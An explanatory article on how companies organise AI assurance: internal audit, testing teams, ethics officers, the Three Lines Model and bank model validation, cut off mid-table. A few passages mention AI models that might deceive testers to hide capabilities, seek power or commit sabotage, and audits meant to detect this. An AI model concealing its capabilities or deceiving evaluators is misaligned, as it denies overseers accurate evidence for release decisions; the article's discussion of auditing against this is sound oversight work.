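# How Companies Organise AI Assurance: Internal Audit, Testing Teams, Ethics Officers and Proof for Regulators

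## What AI assurance is and who does it inside a company

AI assurance is the work of giving people good reason to believe that a company controls the risks of its AI systems. It produces statements backed by evidence, for example that the company tested a system properly before release or that its limits on who can use a system work. The company's board, customers and regulators rely on these statements. For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, the concern is often a dangerous capability or the theft of a model. For a bank or an employer that uses AI to choose between applicants, the concern is more likely to be error or discrimination.

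Companies can do this work themselves or pay someone else. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government estimated the British market at about 524 companies and £1.01 billion of value added in 2024, with third-party firms making up only a small part of it.

AI assurance is a young field, and its terms are used loosely. *AI assessments*, by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, notes that policy texts sometimes use "assurance", "audit", "certification" and "verification" interchangeably, and that some people stretch "audit" to cover investigative journalism. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, a joint report by the American and Canadian accountancy bodies similarly complains that some consultancies and internal audit teams offer "assurance" without necessarily following the professional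 standards that bind accountants.

### Assurance, evaluation, audit, compliance and certification

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) sets the worldwide standards for internal auditing. Its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines assurance as a statement intended to raise stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls, based on a comparison with established criteria. A control is any measure meant to limit a risk, such as a required test or a release sign-off. For example, a lender's head of internal audit provides assurance by telling the board that every credit model released last year passed the tests in the company's policy.

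An evaluation is a narrower exercise, a test of what an AI system does or can do. For example, engineers might run a credit model on 50,000 old applications and count how many of the borrowers it rated safe later defaulted. In an audit, someone systematically checks evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An auditor might pull the files on ten model releases and report that two went out without a test the policy requires. Compliance is the state of adhering to laws, contracts, policies and other requirements. A lender that tells rejected applicants why they were turned down, where the law requires it, complies on that point whether or not anyone has checked.

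Certification is a formal attestation that something meets a published standard. A lender might be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, but its scoring model could still be poor, because the certificate covers only how the lender manages AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, warns in *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* that people sometimes mistake ISO/IEC 42006 for a standard covering all AI audits. Accreditation is a national body's confirmation that a certifier or testing firm is competent to do its job.

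The categories overlap in practice. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, in which an independent party calculates selection or scoring rates for people of different races, ethnicities and sexes. Most engineers would call that calculation an evaluation.

A default rate of 4% among borrowers whom the model rated safe gives a board no assurance until someone has decided what rate is acceptable and checked that the figure is right. Deciding what is acceptable is often the harder step. The accountancy bodies' report, as summarised by Accounting Today, lists the lack of suitable criteria as one of the main obstacles to assurance. Without agreed criteria for fairness or explainability, any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. Many AI systems also change after they are tested, so the evidence goes out of date.

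### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants grade assurance by how much work supports it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, sets out two grades. They differ in engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong (wrong enough to matter to its users). For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the work must still increase users' confidence by more than a trivial amount.

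ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* gives sample wording for each level. For reasonable assurance, the auditor states a positive conclusion, such as "in our opinion, the management assertion on XYZ is reasonably stated", while for limited assurance the conclusion is negative, that "nothing came to our attention to indicate" that the assertion is materially wrong. If a lender's managers assert that they tested every credit model according to policy, an auditor giving limited assurance might interview the testers and read a handful of files. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would draw a larger sample and perhaps repeat some of the tests. Neither level is a guarantee, since engagement risk never falls to zero.

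Limited assurance can also range from barely meaningful to just short of reasonable assurance, so a reader has to look at what the auditor did. ICAEW cautions against assuming that it always resembles the familiar half-year review of a listed company's accounts, where the auditor can rely on double-entry books and the previous year's full audit. For a newer subject, such as a company's carbon footprint, the records may be one employee's spreadsheet. Many companies' records of AI testing are probably closer to that spreadsheet than to double-entry books.

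*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adapts the idea to frontier developers and proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, an auditor typically spends a few weeks testing a model from the outside and accepts most of the company's statements without verifying them. The auditor might conclude that there was no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Some professions would not count this as an audit. At the next level, the auditor works for months, reproduces a sample of the company's own evaluations and confirms that staff followed the release rules. The top two levels are meant to detect deliberate deception as well as honest error, but they were very difficult or not yet achievable when the paper appeared.

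### The Three Lines Model

The Three Lines Model is the usual way to describe who gives assurance to whom inside a company. It comes from corporate governance and is older than the current concern with AI. Its exact origin is unclear, but banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and explicit mentions appeared around 2003. The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey by Huibers of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said that their organisation followed it. The IIA published a version in 2013 as the "Three Lines of Defense" and dropped "of Defense" when it revised the model in 2020. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model* explains that "defense" had become too narrow a word for auditors who also advise.

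The model exists because board members answer to the owners for what the company does but may meet only a few times a year. Much of what they know also comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

In the IIA's scheme, the board decides how much risk the company will accept and delegates running the company to management. The first and second lines are both part of management. First-line staff make and deliver the product and manage its risks. Second-line staff, such as risk managers and compliance officers, advise and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two work. Managers typically report to the board through the chief executive. A chief risk officer may also report to the board directly, but still counts as part of management.

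The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, answers primarily to the board. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and its resources, and can hold meetings without managers present. The chief audit executive may also report to a senior manager for administrative purposes.

Internal audit may not run what it audits, because it would then be judging its own work. Under the IIA's principles, internal auditors make no management decisions and do not give assurance on any activity they are responsible for or recently were. If a chief audit executive also runs compliance, a qualified third party must audit it. For the same reason, a testing team inside management is never fully independent, however senior the person it reports to. The IIA regards people who design controls and set limits as taking part in the work. One person may combine first- and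 second-line roles, but nobody can hold a management role and independently audit it.

Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* argues that frontier AI companies lack good practice in risk governance and should adopt internal audit from older industries. Schuett had already applied the full three-lines model to AI companies in a 2023 article. In that article, the first line is the people who research and build the systems. Responsibility for risk starts with the research lead or product manager and rises to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Risk management and legal teams form the second line. Safety, ethics and policy teams could also belong there, but they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, so assigning them the duty may not be enough. The third line is internal audit. Big technology companies already had internal audit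 departments, but these paid little attention to the harm AI might do to society. Most of the smaller research labs had no internal audit department and would have to create one.

Critics object that the model can create false security. When three groups share a risk, each may be less careful because it believes another has it covered. Arndorfer and Minto, writing about banks in 2015, added that first-line staff are rewarded more for profit than for caution, that the second line is too close to them and often lacks the skill to challenge them, and that the quality of internal audit depends on its auditors. Second-line staff may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

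Defenders reply that these are faults in how companies apply the model. They say that, when applied properly, it gives each risk an owner and has internal audit look for gaps, including gaps in the model's own operation. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whom Schuett quotes, still call it "the most carefully articulated risk management system that has so far been developed". This is a fair answer to the charge that the design is confused, but it doesn't show that the design reduces risk, and there seem to be no good studies showing that it does. The model is popular, and companies that used it have still had scandals, but both facts have other explanations and are only weak evidence of whether it works.

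### Two meanings of "internal audit"

People outside corporate governance often use "internal audit" to mean any audit a company does of itself. In this loose sense, a testing team, or any other competent team, can do an internal audit by working through a checklist on a new model, comparing the results with company policy and writing up a conclusion.

An internal audit function is a standing body that evaluates the company's risk management to give the board objective assurance, and it is organisationally independent of senior management. Schuett uses these differences in scope, purpose and position to distinguish it from an internal audit procedure. The function can be a single person, and a company can contract it out. A review that managers assign to their own staff before a launch, with the results going back to those same managers, does not qualify.

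Whether an auditor counts as internal or external depends on the definition. Schuett treats METR, a research organisation that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, as an external auditor, although METR does not call itself an auditor. Birhane and colleagues (2024) classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the company, and by that test METR would be internal.

### A worked example: a lender's scoring model

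Take an imaginary lender that is about to release an AI model to score people who apply for personal loans.

| Who | What they do | What they leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Developers (first line) | Train the model on past loans, test it on loans it has not seen, compare error and approval rates between groups, fix what they find | A model file with purpose, data, test results and known limits, for the testing team |
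| Testing team (second line) | Rerun the developers' tests with their own code, add cases the developers left out, challenge the pass marks | A validation report with findings and conditions for release, for the chief risk officer |
| Ethics officer (usually second line) | Asks whether the lender should use each kind of data at all, who bears the mistakes, and how a rejected applicant can contest a score | An impact assessment with a recommendation, for the executive who decides on release |
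| Internal audit (third line) | Takes this release and a sample of others, checks that staff followed the release policy and closed the findings, repeats a few tests | An audit report with a conclusion and required actions, for the board's audit committee |
| Outside auditor | Checks the lender's claims about the model, or its management of AI, against criteria fixed in the contract | An assurance report or a certificate, for the board, investors or a regulator |
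| Board | Sets the limits on risk, questions managers and auditors, orders changes | A statement of how much risk it accepts, and minutes of what it decided |

The decision to release belongs to management, and the executive who signs the release record owns the risk.

Suppose the model treats a missing credit history as a bad one and so rejects young people and recent immigrants who would have repaid. The developers miss this because nearly all the past loans in their data went to people with full histories. The testing team tries made-up applicants with little or no credit history, finds the problem and requires a fix before release. The ethics officer may identify the same applicants by asking who has no credit history, and may also question whether a machine should score them at all.

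Then the head of lending, who has a launch date to meet, persuades the testing team to downgrade the finding to "minor". An internal auditor who compares the draft validation report with the final one will see the change, and can take it to the audit committee even if the head of lending objects. Internal audit would probably not rediscover the flaw by examining the model itself. An outside auditor could also catch the change if the contract covers validation records, but most likely not in a three-week engagement on the model's overall accuracy.

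### Four views on who should do it

Most companies could use all of these people, but there is disagreement over who should have the main responsibility. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) supports a standing internal audit function that reports to the board and checks everything from single models to the company's governance. Those who favour testing teams argue that only specialists who test the systems themselves can tell whether the developers' tests were any good. Those who favour an ethics officer want one named person to answer for social harms that tests and audits can miss. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for outside auditors on the grounds that a company with a financial stake in a release cannot credibly vouch for its own safety.

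The views differ on what counts as acceptable evidence, how independent the assessors are, how much authority they have, and what the work costs. Internal auditors rely largely on records of what staff did, testers on how the system behaves, ethics officers on judgments about who might be harmed, and outside auditors on whatever the company lets them see. Testing teams and ethics officers are usually part of management. Internal auditors are separate from management but paid by the company, and outside auditors often depend on the company for their fee. A tester can delay a launch if the release policy requires their sign-off, while an auditor usually has to persuade a board or a regulator to act. The cost can be one salary, a permanent department, or a series of outside engagements that become more expensive as the level of assurance rises.

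## The case for internal audit

Supporters of internal audit point out that directors depend for information on executives who may tell them what they want to hear. While a chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, the chief audit executive can tell it how far to trust that estimate, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed. Schuett argues that frontier developers need this second opinion because the methods for assessing AI risk are new and some will probably prove inadequate.

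Francesca Gomez and colleagues also argue, in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, that existing checks appear to leave gaps. Outside specialists test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and certifiers check parts of the developers' security. But a model can pass all its tests while far too many employees can copy its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough computing power could use to run it. Managers can also approve a release without the sign-offs that company policy requires. When the paper appeared in December 2025, there was little evidence that anyone checked controls like these, or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. These are published policies that set out which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable.

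Internal auditors are well placed to do this checking. Under the profession's standards, they should have access to any record, system or employee they need, whereas an outside evaluator sees only what the contract allows. They also stay at the company between audits, so they learn how staff really work and can check a year later whether a fix has lasted.

### What internal auditors could do at a frontier developer

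Internal auditors could check whether managers are right to trust a developer's evaluations. Schuett gives four reasons for doubt. The developer may never have tested for a particular capability. A laboratory result may be a poor guide to what the model does in real use. The people who test a model during training are often its builders, who want to release it. Most evaluations also measure only behaviour, so a model capable of deceiving its testers could hide what it can do. Auditors could question how the developer picks its evaluations, sit in on meetings about the results and challenge convenient interpretations of them. With enough technical skill, they could also test for deception themselves.

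Safety frameworks create a similar problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed in their early frameworks to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be very expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. They may follow the framework's wording but neglect its purpose. An auditor who attends the meetings, interviews the staff and reads the documents has a fair chance of noticing this.

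Internal audit would also keep the board better informed. In 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of the directors later had to resign after an outcry. Those directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett concedes that such reports should be read with caution and that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. Still, the episode suggests that a lot can depend on what a board is told and who tells it.

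Schuett's last suggestion is that internal audit could receive whistleblower complaints. For example, an engineer might think a model shows early signs of seeking power, while a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. Because internal audit is independent of management, the engineer might trust it more than they would trust another department. It is also inside the company, so the engineer would not have to disclose dangerous technical details to outsiders. However, handling such complaints is not a typical job for internal auditors.

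Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These are associations, and a well-run company may have both good auditors and good results for other reasons. The studies also don't show whether internal audit would help frontier AI companies, where Schuett found no internal audit function.

### An audit cycle, step by step

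The cycle begins with a charter, a board-approved document that sets out the function's purpose, powers and reporting line. Morrison (2026), in *Internal audit function comprehensive benchmarking*, summarises a survey of 373 heads of internal audit, mostly in the United States. Most of those surveyed answer directly to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Next, the auditors study the company's goals and rank its risks, usually by likelihood and impact. They focus on residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company applies its controls. Gomez and colleagues give an invented risk register for a frontier developer. Catastrophic cyberattacks by outsiders who misuse the model score 15, and so does the theft of model weights by a state. The risk that an evaluation misses a dangerous capability scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model by company staff scores 8. An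 arrow beside each score shows whether the risk is rising.

The auditors then list everything they could audit, which is called the audit universe. To build it, they can trace how a risk would turn into harm and ask which control should stop it at each point. For the cyberattack, the developer's evaluations should show before release that the model can help attackers. A classifier, a program that screens the model's answers, should block the harmful ones. Monitoring should detect misuse that the classifier misses, and an incident team should contain it. Somebody also decides whether to release the model at all. Each of these controls becomes an area to audit, and one area may matter to several risks.

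The chief audit executive turns the list into a plan, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The invented plan sets aside 100 days in the first quarter for the cyber evaluations, 100 in the second for the classifier and 80 in the third for incident response. The IIA's standards require auditors to reassess the underlying risks at least once a year, and its guidance recommends a review every quarter. AI risks can change within months. In August 2025 Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which humans using its model still closely directed operations. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work.

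During fieldwork, auditors gather evidence about the controls in one area. They ask whether a control would work if staff followed it (its design) and whether it works in practice (its operation). Suppose a lender requires a second person to review every change to its credit model. An auditor can judge the design by reading the rule and asking whether the reviewer has enough time and knowledge. To judge the operation, the auditor might pick forty changes and look for evidence that a second person reviewed each one before it went live.

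The auditors report to both management and the board. In Gomez and colleagues' sample finding, a developer's incident logs do not keep enough of users' conversations, and routine deletion has destroyed key data before anyone could investigate. The auditors rate the finding as medium because the gap makes repeat incidents more likely. They recommend keeping flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days. Management responds with an action, an owner and a due date. The auditors then ask for evidence that the change has happened before they close the finding.

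### What to audit

A developer that sets up an internal audit function has to decide what to audit, who will do the work, how often, and with what access. Gomez and colleagues divide what can be audited into three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits cover the technical and organisational defences around it, such as access limits, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits look at who makes decisions, what they know when they decide, and whether anyone can challenge them.

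The table gives their ratings. Decay is the speed at which a finding goes out of date, and friction is the disruption to releases.

| Level of audit | Decay | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Low | High | Medium |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but that evidence goes out of date quickly because people keep inventing new ways to get round safeguards and the next model may behave differently. These audits also need scarce specialists and can delay a release. For system-level audits, companies can borrow established methods and staff from IT and security auditing, and the systems change more slowly than models do. Governance-level audits rely mainly on interviews and documents.

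The cheaper levels of audit leave gaps. A system-level audit may show that the company would notice a successful attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. A governance-level audit can find a sensible committee with good minutes while the controls it relies on are failing. Because of these gaps, Gomez and colleagues see value in combining the levels, despite the cost. Auditors can then compare what the board believes with what the systems do.

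These ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and the rating that governance audits go out of date slowly looks optimistic. The same paper notes that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025, and that rapid growth can create new teams that don't follow established processes. A finding about who approves a release could go out of date quickly in a company that keeps reorganising.

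### Who should staff it

In-house auditors know the developer and can work with sensitive material inside its security systems, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A developer that fully outsources internal audit can start quickly and draw on the outside firm's experience with other companies. However, the firm has to learn how the developer works, and the developer must send sensitive information outside or limit what the auditors see. The firm may also have a conflict of interest if it sells the developer consultancy or software.

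Gomez and colleagues prefer co-sourcing, a mixture of in-house and outside auditors. An internal chief audit executive is responsible for the charter, the plan and reporting to the board, and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The executive can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and give a specialist only what the task requires. The specialists supply skills that the internal team lacks and make the findings more believable to outsiders. In the paper's ratings, co-sourcing comes first or joint first on independence, expertise and cost, and falls behind only on information security, where in-house staff are safer.

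A company can change its mix of in-house and outsourced audit over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit entirely in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A frontier developer could take a similar path, though its secrets are more dangerous than a bank's.

A company that co-sources audit work has to settle who owns a finding and who makes sure the problem is fixed. Limited access can also make the specialist's contribution much less useful. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect much of the sensitive evidence. A review like this can expose weak reasoning, but it depends on the company being honest about the facts.

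### How often, and with what access

In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits governance and the more stable systems, and would reserve half-yearly or quarterly audits for fast-changing risks or the period after a serious incident. If an unexpected problem arises, a company can order a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance.

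Continuous auditing is the most ambitious option. Software constantly collects evidence and checks controls, so auditors can learn within hours if, for example, someone switches off logging on a server that holds model weights. Staff also get fewer requests for documents. But the software is expensive to build, handles a lot of sensitive data, and needs to be audited itself.

Speed is a constraint. A model-level audit of 100 working days would occupy one auditor for about 20 weeks, and by the paper's count a major new model appears roughly every 110 days. A developer that wanted a full audit of every major model before release would need either many auditors or a slower release schedule.

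The last choice is access. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company means to govern itself.
- Procedural information covers the methods and documents through which staff carry out policy.
- Operational information comes from interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, and shows what staff do in practice.
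- Technical information includes model weights, system logs and evaluation data.

Gomez and colleagues see no good reason to withhold organisation charts and minutes, because these carry little security risk. A leak of model weights, by contrast, could be catastrophic. An auditor who may not speak to staff or see incident records can only judge whether the controls look sound as written. At Boeing, auditors examining the 737 MAX programme found that staff systematically failed to follow written procedures, which they could not have learned from the procedures alone.

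A developer can give auditors technical access without giving them everything. It can let them examine material in a "clean room", a workspace with no outside network and no means of copying files. It can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they make. If it still refuses access, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not see.

### Testing an AI product as an auditor would

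Gomez and colleagues describe how to run an audit function but say less about how an auditor should examine a single product. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), nearly all of whom worked at Google, partly fill this gap in an older paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. It sets out a method for auditing an AI product before its launch. Outside researchers had already exposed serious faults in commercial AI, including facial analysis systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But such audits usually came after release, and the auditors could not see the training data. A team of employees could see that data and act earlier.

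The method is internal audit in the loose sense, since any capable team of employees could use it. Raji and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients, one wanting a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and the other a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors ask what the product is for and whom it could harm. They review the ethics of the proposed use and assess its social impact, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups, but they hardly examine the system itself. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed or excluded customer, while for the screening tool it is the death of a child or the break-up of a family.

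In the mapping stage, the auditors establish who built each part of the system and how the parts fit together. They interview engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. The photo booth looks less trivial at this stage because it may not work for people who smile differently, including some autistic people and people from cultures with other norms about smiling.

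Next, the auditors collect artifacts, the documents that the product team should have produced during development. These include a model card, which describes a model's intended use and test results, and a datasheet, which describes where its data came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can make the team write it. The smile detector's training photographs are fairly balanced between women and men, but about 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger.

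In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the system fail. They might show the smile detector faces chosen to confuse it, and give the screening tool varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They rank each failure by how likely and how severe it is.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. For the photo booth, the plan might be to retrain the model on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off unless a customer turns it on. The company might cancel the screening tool. The auditors keep the evidence in a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, so that others can reconstruct the decisions.

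Raji and colleagues admit that auditors share an interest with the company that employs them. Their method also doesn't specify how large a difference in performance between groups is acceptable, though engineers will want a number.

The paper is now best read as history. It predates ChatGPT and best suits a product with one defined use, because a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. Its five stages are still a sensible order of work for a lender or an employer with a single scoring tool. In 2022, Minkkinen and colleagues wrote about continuous auditing as a way to keep up with systems that change after launch. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research now specialise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and deception. Schuett, and later Gomez and colleagues, wrote about the company as a whole and who should report to its board.

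### How many internal auditors cover AI

Loupe (2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their plans, in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, an article for the accountancy magazine CPA Practice Advisor. KPMG's *CAE economic outlook 2026* (2026) reports a poll on audit committees' priorities in which AI governance got 38%, compared with 14% for cybersecurity.

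AI assessments can range from a short look at a policy to months of testing, so we can't infer much about their depth from the 77%. The IIA's *Internal audit is being asked to do more with less* cites a survey by the IIA's research foundation of 373 North American heads of audit in late 2025. Cybersecurity and IT together took up about 20% of audit effort in most sectors. If AI reviews mostly fall under those categories, they get a modest part of the auditors' time.

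Most organisations have a policy for AI, but "far fewer" test it, according to Klokner's *AI in the Audit Room* (2026) in the trade publication Compliance Week. The article gives no precise figure, but other surveys support the claim. Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) asked 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% used AI, but only about 25% said their organisation had a strong governance framework in place. Where an organisation has not set rules for AI, auditors cannot easily test compliance.

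In a survey by the IIA and the software company AuditBoard, published in February 2026, 51% of respondents said their internal audit function advised management on AI governance or policy updates. This advice may be useful where a company has no policy, but auditors who helped to design one are poorly placed to judge it later.

Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) offers some evidence that internal audits find real errors. In this survey by a company that sells reporting software, 26% of executives said that internal audits had detected AI errors that had already reached outsiders or board members. Testing the controls before publication might have prevented some of these errors.

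Figures on auditors' own use of AI are much higher and easy to confuse with these. Gartner (2026) polled 161 chief audit executives in May and found that 93% of their functions used AI to some extent, while 60% had no formal strategy for it. A team that uses a chatbot to summarise its findings may not know how to audit a credit model.

### Internal audit and the frontier safety frameworks

Using public information, Schuett found that the frontier developers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to have an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. They may have had these without publicising them, or under other names.

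Schuett picks out provisions in the early safety frameworks that gave duties to the board. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in late 2023, required the board to be involved in certain decisions and allowed it to overrule management. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to approve changes to it. These powers are a reason to want internal audit, since a board that can overrule managers needs information from someone other than those managers.

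In 2025 Anthropic's internal stress-testing team reviewed the company's sabotage report, alongside an outside review by METR. A team like this has technical knowledge that most auditors lack, but it would count as internal audit only if it reported to the board and stayed out of the work it reviews. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may push developers further towards internal audit, because it asks them to make someone responsible for giving the board assurance about systemic risk, though they can choose who.

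### Do enough auditors understand AI?

The most obvious objection is that internal auditors don't know enough about AI, and many of them agree. Radical Compliance's *Internal Audit in Tumultuous Times* reports that only 28% of respondents to an AuditBoard survey were confident that they could audit AI risks effectively. The survey, which covered 213 audit leaders in 2025, also appears in *Focus on the Future 2026*, published under AuditBoard's new name, Optro. The company sells audit software, so it has some interest in finding that auditors are unprepared, but outside auditors see a related problem. According to Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI And What It Means*, 33% of the audit partners polled in spring 2026 cited insufficient AI expertise and control capability inside companies.

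Schuett accepts that few people have expertise in both auditing and AI. He recommends that developers teach AI to some experienced auditors and teach auditing to some people who know AI governance. Gomez and colleagues suggest hiring outside specialists for the hardest work. They also point out that system-level and governance-level audits need less knowledge of machine learning.

This is a good reply for much of what internal auditors do. Someone who has spent ten years auditing access controls at a bank can check who is able to copy a model's weights. The reply is less convincing for model-level audits. A chief audit executive who can't tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one has to take the specialist's word, and the board relies on that executive. Capacity is also a problem. Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of audit leaders lost staff in 2025, up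 from 11% in 2024 and close to the 19% in 2009, after the financial crisis.

### Can an audit pass while the controls fail?

Auditors spend much of their time with documents, but a company can have excellent documents and poor controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, which would have reassured an auditor who asked only whether it had the right policies. But investigators found that it had left known software weaknesses unpatched, and attackers exploited them.

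Supporters of internal audit can reply that this would have been a bad audit, or at least an incomplete one. A system-level auditor could take a list of known weaknesses and check whether anyone had patched them on a sample of servers. At an AI developer, an auditor could similarly send the model requests that its safeguards should block, then check whether the requests appeared in the monitoring logs and whether anyone responded.

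I find no flaw in this logic, but it removes part of internal audit's appeal.

Audits that are cheap and easy to schedule are the most likely to miss a failure like Equifax's. Audits that would catch one require access to live systems, and audits of models also require the specialists who are hardest to find.

### Do repeated audits wear teams down?

In each audit, staff have to give interviews, supply documents and later answer questions about whether they have fixed the problems. At a frontier developer, these are often the same safety and security staff who are trying to reduce the risks. Gomez and colleagues treat the audited teams' time as a limit on auditing, separate from the number of auditors. Schuett adds that researchers and executives may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and may resist them if they fear an audit will expose flaws in their work.

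Boards can also tire of separate reports from compliance staff, internal auditors and outside auditors. Directors may struggle to see which risks matter, and the reports may still leave gaps. Schuett proposes coordinating the checkers so that they use the same terms, share information and combine their reports where they can. The IIA's standards already call for chief audit executives to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work.

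Coordination also saves the audited teams from repeating some work. Auditors can reuse evidence from one review in the next, schedule their visits away from releases, collect routine records automatically and reserve frequent audits for the areas that change fastest. Some burden remains, and some of the delay is deliberate. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors might have found flaws in its risk assessments and added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay could also benefit the developer, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

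## The case for a dedicated testing and assurance team

Those who favour a dedicated testing team think a company should put most of its assurance effort into testing. An auditor can confirm that someone tested a model, but someone with the right skills has to test it first. Testers who know machine learning can read a model's code, rerun the developers' tests and build another model for comparison.

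Testers also start work while a model is still being developed. If they find that a credit model rejects people who would have repaid, the developers can change a variable or collect more data before launch. If an auditor finds the same flaw a year after launch, the model will already have wrongly rejected thousands of applicants.

Internal and outside auditors also depend on the team's results. If nobody measured the model's errors for people with short credit histories, an auditor can read every document in the file and still miss the problem. A good auditor might notice that the test is missing, but would then need a tester to run it.

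Banks have run teams like this for many years, and their supervisors have written unusually detailed guidance on how to do it.

### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model or uses a sound one for the wrong purpose. The agencies had in mind the statistical models that banks use to grant credit, set prices and estimate losses, but the same approach suits machine learning.

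Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of its models, since nobody can test a model they don't know about. The UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, later specified in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) that each entry should give the model's intended and actual use, its known limitations, the findings from validation and the people responsible. A single inventory for the whole bank also shows where one model feeds another, and so where an error could spread.

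Validation means checking that a model performs as expected and is fit for its purpose. SR 11-7 gave this job to people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. They examined its design, compared its predictions with what later happened, and monitored it after launch because customers and markets change. A model trained on borrower data from a period of low interest rates may make inaccurate predictions when rates rise.

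The central idea in SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on them. Challenge isn't effective if the lending department ignores a junior analyst who finds an error, or if a committee of senior executives approves every model because none of them understands the tests.

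### A validation, step by step

The imaginary lender from earlier has a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a personal loan. All the numbers here are invented. The lender has set two pass marks. The model may reject no more than 12% of the people who would have repaid, and it must catch at least 70% of those who would have defaulted.

The validator starts with the design, asking what the model is for and what the developers assumed. The flaw in the earlier example could arise if the developers recorded a missing credit history as zero on-time payments. The validator can catch this by reading the documents and code before running anything.

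Reading a model is less useful when it combines hundreds of variables in ways that no theory explains. Here American regulators accept other evidence, such as measures of which variables drive a score, or a comparison with another model. For the comparison, the validator might build a simple scorecard from ten variables. If the complex model performs only slightly better, the lender should ask whether the complexity is justified.

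Next, the validator checks whether the data are accurate and whether past borrowers resemble future applicants. One in ten past borrowers had less than two years of credit history, but the lender now plans to offer loans through a phone app, where it expects that share to be much higher. The records also cover only people who received a loan, so nobody knows how many rejected applicants would have repaid, and this gap is harder to fill.

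The validator then runs the model on 10,000 past loans that the developers kept out of the training data. The results show whether the model learned general patterns or only memorised its training examples. Some of the loans should come from a later period than the training data, because a model that fits one set of economic conditions can fail when they change.

| | Two years of history or more | Less than two years | All borrowers |
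|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 8,200 | 800 | 9,000 |
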